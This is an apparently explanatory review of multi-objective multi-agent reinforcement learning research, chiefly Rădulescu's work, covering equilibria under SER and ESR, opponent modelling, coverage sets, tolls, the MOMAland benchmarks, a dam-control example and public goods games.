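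The same paper compares equilibria under the two criteria. Any pure-strategy equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR, but the reverse is guaranteed only if no player can gain from mixing results. This condition matters in the third game above, where (L, L) gives (4, 1) and (L, M) gives (1, 2). Rădulescu and her co-authors list (L, L) as an equilibrium under SER, but a column player who plays M one time in six gets (3.5, 1.17), which is worth about 4.08 to that player instead of 4. So (L, L) is only nearly stable. (M, M), which they also list, gives (3, 2) and is an exact equilibrium.

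*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) explained why a multi-objective game may have no equilibrium. It showed that a multi-objective game with known, continuous utility functions is equivalent to a single-objective game with infinitely many actions, where each mixed strategy in the first game becomes one action in the second. For instance, a player who can play L with any probability from 0 to 1 has a continuous range of actions, like a firm setting a price. Game theorists already knew that such single-objective games may have no equilibrium in pure strategies but always have one in mixed strategies.

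A mixed strategy in the second game is a lottery over mixed strategies in the first, which Röpke and colleagues call a hierarchical strategy. If utility functions are continuous, an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies always exists. Röpke's dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), which Rădulescu co-supervised, brings these results together.

In the (Im)balancing act, the row player could toss a coin once and then play only L or only R for the whole series, while the column player always plays M. Either way, the row player gets 10 and the column player gets 3, as in the ESR equilibrium. Neither gains by switching, as long as both commit before the series starts. A column player who could react after seeing L repeatedly would move to R. Röpke suggests that hierarchical strategies suit cases such as an auction where bidders give a strategy to an automated auctioneer and can't change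 it between rounds.

The translation also works in reverse for many games with a continuous range of actions. Röpke rewrote a pricing contest between two firms as a game with vector payoffs and had each firm repeatedly respond to the other's past behaviour. The firms found both known equilibria. In each, one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. When Röpke set a minimum price of 4, which ruled out both equilibria, the firms settled on 22.99 each, which is not an equilibrium of the original contest.

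### Anticipating what an opponent will learn

The agents in the 2020 experiments treated each other as part of the environment. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents do better when they model each other. In the more ambitious form of modelling, opponent learning awareness, an agent anticipates how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 for agents with a single objective.

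Vector payoffs make this harder, because an agent may know what the other receives without knowing how the other values it. It therefore can't calculate which way the other will adjust. Rădulescu and her co-authors had the agent estimate this from experience:

1. The agent keeps its own policy fixed for 100 plays and counts the other's actions. Their frequencies serve as an estimate of the other's policy.
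2. It compares this estimate with the previous one and divides the change by an assumed learning rate, which gives an estimate of the other's latest update.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to as many as 50 recent updates. This is a regression method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The inputs are the two agents' policies, and the output is the update that followed.
4. It predicts the other's next update, or several updates in a row. Only the prediction feeds into the next step, not the uncertainty.
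5. It adjusts its own policy to increase its utility against the policy it expects the other to have.

The experiments used five two-player games: the (Im)balancing act, the third game from the earlier paper, and three smaller versions of these. Three of the five games were meant to have equilibria, and the other two have none. Each experiment ran for 3,000 episodes, with results averaged over 30 trials.

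As a benchmark, the agents first played with full access to each other's policies and utility functions. In the three games with equilibria, they reached the listed equilibria about 98 to 99% of the time, counting the nearly stable (L, L), and they avoided an inferior equilibrium in the third game. In the (Im)balancing act, the column agent settled on M while the row agent divided its play almost equally between L and R. This resembles the correlated equilibrium, although the agents received no signal.

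In the more realistic experiments, agents could observe only actions and payoffs. Even basic agents with no model of the opponent usually reached an equilibrium in games with a listed equilibrium. If only one agent estimated the other's current policy, outcomes shifted towards that agent's preferred equilibrium. Anticipating how the other agent would learn added less. ACOLAM, one method that does this, mostly matched the simpler approach of estimating the current policy and had a visible advantage only in the third game.

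Another method, LOLAM, updates its policy by simulating plays against the predicted opponent. Two LOLAM agents behaved much like the agents with full information, including in the games without equilibria, where the other methods tended to favour the column player. Looking further ahead didn't help a LOLAM agent reach its preferred outcome more often. When LOLAM faced ACOLAM, ACOLAM sometimes won by learning faster. In one game, LOLAM began with its preferred action but gave it up after ACOLAM had already settled on its own.

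In the (Im)balancing act, if the row agent mixes L and R evenly while the column agent plays M, the average payoff is (2, 2). Under SER, this is the best possible result for the column agent and the worst for the row agent, although Rădulescu and colleagues describe LOLAM's result in this game as a middle ground. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the row agent could gain by always playing L. This outcome may hold because the row agent anticipates that the column agent would answer L with R, which would cancel the gain.

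### How much this supports the 2022 reply

Vamplew and colleagues write that single-objective games always have a Nash equilibrium, while multi-objective games may not, even when everyone knows the utility functions. They don't mention that an equilibrium can be missing only under scalarised expected returns (SER) with non-linear utility. An agent that cares about each individual interaction, or that uses a weighted sum of its objectives, is playing an ordinary game with scalar payoffs, however many objectives it has.

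They also cite research by Ayumi Igarashi and colleagues on how agents form coalitions. With one criterion, stable groupings always exist in these games, but with several they may not, even if utilities are linear and known. This example doesn't depend on SER. However, a known linear utility function turns each coalition's value into a single number for each agent. The instability arises because agents weigh the criteria differently, and scalar rewards can represent that if each agent has its own reward.

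The equivalence with continuous games further weakens the claim of a fundamental difference. Röpke writes that it explains "several known pathologies" of multi-objective games, and missing equilibria are also a familiar feature of single-objective games with infinitely many actions. The reply's point still holds in part, because under SER a table with one number per player in each cell can't represent the (Im)balancing act, where the value of a mixture isn't the average of its parts. A designer who models a social situation with such a table could predict a stable outcome where there is none. To keep scalar payoffs, the designer has to treat a whole mixed strategy as one action, much as a commuter with a monthly budget has to treat a month of trips as one run.

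That is a reason to choose the model carefully, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim that agents with scalar rewards can develop social intelligence. Without an equilibrium, agents have no stable point to reach as they adjust to each other, but they may still learn a great deal while adjusting. The experiments can't settle the matter either, because they involved two agents with at most three actions each, in games with no changing situation to perceive or remember.

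## Choosing a method: the survey, the practical guide and her research programme

In the games above, every player has a known utility function, and the question is whether play reaches a stable outcome. Designers of real systems often don't know what their users want, and stability may not be what they need most. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues work out what would count as a solution by asking whether the agents all receive the same reward vector or each receive their own, and whether they share one utility function, have individual ones, or are judged by a social rule, such as a city's policy on congestion.

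Depending on the answers, the designer should look for a coverage set, an equilibrium or a mechanism. A coverage set includes a best policy for every utility function the users might have. A mechanism is a system of payments that steers self-interested agents towards a socially good result.

| | Shared utility | Individual utilities | Social rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same reward** | Coverage set | Equilibrium, or negotiation over a coverage set | Mechanism |
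| **Own rewards** | Treated as individual utilities | Equilibrium or stable coalition | Mechanism |

The survey doesn't treat agents with individual rewards and a shared utility function as a separate case, because agents that value rewards in the same way still have different interests if they receive different rewards.

### Two commuters and a city

The survey's example is a pair of commuters with the same start and destination. A taxi costs 20 euros, or 10 each if they share it, and takes 10 minutes. The train costs 5 euros per person and takes 30 minutes.

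Suppose both commuters work for a company that pays their fares and loses their working time. The company cares only about totals, so the two have the same reward and the same utility. Sharing a taxi costs 20 and takes 20 minutes of staff time, while both taking the train costs 10 and takes 60 minutes. If one takes a taxi and the other the train, the total is 25 in fares and 40 minutes, which is worse than sharing a taxi on both counts. If the pair must do the same thing every day, the coverage set contains just two joint policies, sharing a taxi and both taking the train. The company can decide later how much staff time is worth. If it cares about monthly averages, it can also mix the two policies. For example, sharing a taxi on half the days and taking the train on the rest costs an average of 15 and takes 40 minutes a day.

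Real coverage sets can be far larger. Two commuters who each have two options can make four combinations of choices, but 20 commuters can make more than a million. The designer can keep the set smaller by learning more about the users. If their utility is linear, the designer only needs a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. Otherwise the designer may need a Pareto coverage set, which contains a policy for every result on the Pareto front. The survey cites work by Roijers and others showing that Pareto coverage sets typically grow much faster than convex ones as the number of agents increases.

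Now suppose the commuters pay their own fares, and each puts a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time. Sharing a taxi is worth −10 to each of them, the train −12.5 and a taxi alone −17. Each wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where they share a taxi and one where they both take the train. They could end up taking the train even though both would rather share a taxi. Negotiation could help, as long as both keep to the deal.

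A city government might want less congestion, less pollution or a fairer distribution of delays from the same trips. For fairness, the survey describes a test called Lorenz dominance, which sorts everyone's results from worst to best and keeps a running total. Results of (2, 8) for two people become (2, 10), and (5, 5) becomes (5, 10). The equal split wins because it is at least as good at every position and better at one. The test never prefers a more equal result that leaves the worst-off person worse off.

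The city can charge tolls to get the result it wants. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), which Rădulescu co-wrote, reports a simulation of 4,200 drivers on a road network where a shortcut makes everyone slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Drivers who cared only about time all learned to take the shortcut, and their average travel time was 18. It would be 15 if they ignored the shortcut and split evenly between the other two routes. The researchers then added a toll based on the delay each driver causes others. Even a weight of 0.1 on the toll reduced the average time, and drivers learned the best arrangement when the weight was at least 0.5.

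Each driver used a weighted sum fixed in advance, so each was in effect learning from a scalar reward. The experiment supports tolls, but it doesn't show that the drivers needed vector rewards.

Many mechanisms also rely on people reporting their preferences truthfully. Designers can set payments that make honesty the best strategy, but Rădulescu and colleagues note that this typically requires near-optimal planning and people who can state their preferences exactly, which not everyone can do. The survey's more encouraging example is a public tender for road maintenance, with cost and traffic disruption as objectives. Whatever penalty the authority puts on disruption, contractors do best by reporting their true costs. The authority can therefore compute a convex coverage set first and choose the penalty after seeing the trade-offs.

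### When a scalar will not do

The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues deals mainly with a single agent. It has eighteen authors, and Hayes and Rădulescu contributed equally. They describe six scenarios in which a designer may not want to fix a scalar reward in advance:

- **Unknown utility:** The designer will learn the priorities only after training. Wind farm operators, for example, can't yet say exactly how much power is worth the extra wear on their turbines.
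- **Decision support:** Users never write down a utility function but can choose from a set of options, like the towns and farms around a reservoir.
- **Known utility:** The designer knows the utility function, but building it into the reward makes the problem too hard to solve.
- **Interactive decision support:** The agent asks users about their preferences while it is learning.
- **Dynamic utility:** Priorities change, as they do when a new government takes over a long military purchasing programme.
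- **Review and adjust:** Users revise their priorities or objectives after seeing the results, as in the 2022 reply. A city might find that its traffic lights keep overall pollution low but expose a school to too much of it, and make pollution near schools a separate objective.

In five of these scenarios, a scalar reward is a problem because nobody is sure of the right one yet or because the right one will change. Only the known-utility scenario gives a reason, a practical one, to avoid scalar reward even when the designer knows exactly what users want.

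The guide then asks the designer to collect whatever is known about the users' utility and decide whether the agent may act at random. Random choice can improve averages, but no one would accept a small chance of the agent emptying a reservoir onto a town. The answers determine what the agent should learn:

| What the designer knows or allows | One policy needed | Several policies needed |
|---|---|---|
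| Linear utility | One ordinary policy | Convex coverage set |
| Non-linear utility, no randomness | One policy that can take past rewards into account | Pareto coverage set of such policies |
| Non-linear utility, randomness allowed | A random mixture of ordinary policies | Convex coverage set, whose policies users can mix |

Only after this does the designer choose an algorithm and, if there are several policies, a way for users to pick one.

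The designer also has to choose between SER and ESR, and the table fits SER better. When the guide came out, researchers had not yet defined a coverage set for ESR, the criterion that suits users who care about every single run.

### One dam, thirty weightings

Hayes and colleagues work through an example in which a dam has to supply water downstream without flooding the land upstream. On average, too little water flows in to meet demand. Keeping the reservoir full helps meet future demand but raises the risk of a flood. The agent observes the water level and decides how much to release.

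The authors assume only that users want more of each objective, so they look for a Pareto coverage set. Their method, MONES, uses a small neural network with 50 hidden neurons. For each connection, it learns a bell curve from which to draw a value, rather than a single fixed value, so each set of draws produces a different policy. In each of 30 rounds, MONES draws 50 policies, runs each ten times and scores the results. Policies score higher if no other policy beats them on both objectives and if their results differ from those of their neighbours. MONES then shifts the bell curves towards higher scores.

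After training, 11 of the 50 policies in the last round were undominated, and 48 were reasonably close to the front. For comparison, a single-objective version of the method was trained 30 times, each time with a different random weighting of the two objectives. Most of the resulting policies had nearly the same result despite the different weights. At the same settings, this approach takes 450,000 simulated runs of the dam, compared with 15,000 for MONES.

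This is a clear win, but it comes from one small problem with two objectives, and it holds only because the goal was a range of policies. Someone who needed a single policy for known weights could have trained the single-objective version once.

### Rădulescu's own argument

In *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, Rădulescu (2024) starts from problems such as climate change, traffic, taxation and infrastructure. Most of them involve several stakeholders and several objectives, so she thinks models should include both. She wants AI tools that strengthen human agency and oversight by showing people the possible trade-offs and explaining them.

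Rădulescu is partly concerned with people delegating decisions to software. The software needs information about what they want, and they need to be able to check what it does. She distinguishes between eliciting people's preferences and, where a decision needs oversight, helping them select a solution. For tolls, a city could ask residents what matters to them, then show officials several schemes with the expected travel times, costs and pollution. She also wants such systems to adapt when preferences change and to detect when an objective is missing.

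Rădulescu argues from examples, and the paper doesn't test such a tool on people. Her claim is also more modest than the 2022 reply's. A city may need to see its trade-offs even if an agent with a scalar reward could become highly intelligent.

She acknowledges that much is still missing. Her group's equilibrium results are for one-shot games, while traffic and epidemics unfold over time. Few learning methods can handle several agents and several objectives in large environments. Research on unknown utilities has mostly covered teams with a shared reward. Researchers still have to work out what counts as a solution when agents receive different rewards and their utilities are unknown. One candidate is a set of policies in which each agent's result is on its own Pareto front, given what the others do, but Felten and colleagues know of few methods that can find such a set.

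Even with a shared reward, efficiency and stability can conflict. Rădulescu says she and Mannion found that in some games, no Nash equilibrium is on the Pareto front. In those games, every efficient agreement gives someone a reason to break it, so a tool that shows only the Pareto front could recommend plans that participants then abandon.

Rădulescu also calls for work on groups of humans and AI systems, which will take expertise from outside computer science. So far, her experiments have mostly involved artificial agents interacting with each other.

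### Shared tests for new methods

MOMAland is meant to speed up this research. Researchers used to rebuild test problems from published descriptions, and small differences could make their results impossible to compare. Felten and colleagues released 13 environments with a common interface, including drones that surround a target without colliding, a version of Connect Four with up to 20 objectives, and the road network with the shortcut. The collection also has tools that turn vector rewards into weighted sums or put all agents under one controller, so that researchers can reuse existing algorithms.

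The first results leave much room for improvement. In one environment, several walking robots carry a package, and the objectives are speed and steadiness. Felten and colleagues trained the robots separately for 20 weightings of the two. In the best of ten repetitions, only four of the 20 resulting policies were undominated.

In another test, 50 or 100 simulated tourists chose between sections of a beach, with crowding and the mix of visitors as objectives. Early in training, when the tourists were still exploring, they found better arrangements than the ones they settled on. They learned more when each received the reward for the whole beach rather than for their own section.

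These algorithms were meant as starting points and were not optimised for efficiency, so the results don't show the limits of the approach. The optimal Pareto front is also unknown for most of the environments, so researchers can compare methods but can't tell how far the best one is from optimal.

### Risk and the common pot

Another experiment tests the effect of agents valuing the same rewards differently. In a public goods game, each player can put coins into a common pot or keep them. The pot is multiplied by a set factor, and all players get an equal share, including those who gave nothing. Suppose two players have four coins each and the factor is 1.5. Each ends up with 6 if both contribute and 4 if neither does. But a player who keeps the coins while the other contributes ends up with 7, the original 4 plus 3 from the pot.

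Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, a paper that Rădulescu co-wrote, treat the share of the pot and the coins kept as two objectives. Each agent's utility is

u = (share of the pot)^β + coins kept

where both amounts are long-run averages, as SER requires. The authors call agents with β above 1 risk-seeking and those with β below 1 risk-averse, because the return from the pot is uncertain.

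In the example, if the other player contributes, an agent with β = 2 does better by contributing too, getting 6² = 36 instead of 3² + 4 = 13. With a factor of 2.5, even an agent with β = 1 does better by contributing, getting 10 instead of 9. But an agent with β = 0.5 still keeps its coins, because it gets √5 + 4, or about 6.2, instead of √10, or about 3.2.

For the experiments, Orzan and colleagues trained a pool of 20 agents, repeatedly drawing four to play ten rounds with a factor between 0.5 and 6.5. In some conditions, the agents saw the factor only with random error. The results for each condition are averages over 20 runs.

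When all agents had β = 0.5, they mostly kept their coins, even in games where cooperation was in everyone's interest. When all had β of 2 or more, they cooperated much more than agents with β = 1. In further experiments, each agent had its own β, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1. With a narrow spread (a standard deviation of 0.5), the group failed to sustain cooperation in the games that most favoured it. With wider spreads, average cooperation increased. Uncertainty about the factor also increased cooperation, but only in the games that gave agents a reason not to cooperate.

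β changes the value of a large share of the pot relative to the coins kept, so "risk-seeking" may not be the best description of its effect. It changed the right choice even in the two-player example, where nothing was uncertain. Under SER, a gamble and a sure payoff with the same average have the same utility, so β can't express a taste for gambling. The result may therefore have less to do with attitudes to risk than with how much agents value what they produce together. It does show that a group can fail to cooperate when its members are neutral only on average.

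### When several objectives are worth the trouble

In her keynote at ALA 2025, Rădulescu compared fixing a scalar in advance with multi-objective learning and asked when multi-objective learning is appropriate. The guide already partly answers this. If the designer knows the users' priorities and they are linear and unlikely to change, one ordinary policy is enough. Vector rewards might still make that policy's decisions easier to explain, but wouldn't improve them.

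The case for multi-objective methods is stronger when people need to see the options before they can choose. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies on controlling a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a scalar reward and got acceptable results, but the second found better policies by trying several utility functions. An engineer who sees only one acceptable policy has little reason to suspect that a better one exists.

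Extra computation is easiest to justify when people will use the extra policies. Learning policies for the dam took one training run instead of 30, but that saving doesn't help someone who wants only one policy.

Evaluation is harder too, because there is no single score for a set of policies. A common measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of results that the set matches or beats. In the dam example, one round of training almost doubled the average utility for a range of possible users, but hypervolume rose by only 30%. The agent may also misestimate its own results, which could lead users to pick the wrong policy and get less than they expected. Hayes and colleagues recommend testing every policy separately before showing it to users.

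Finally, someone has to find out what users want. The guide describes work by Luisa Zintgraf and others, who asked users to compare options and fitted a model of their utility to the answers. This suits a single user with no reason to hide their preferences. Felten and colleagues warn that people with competing interests may gain by concealing theirs. For instance, a commuter who would pay a lot to arrive on time has good reason to hide that from whoever sets the tolls.
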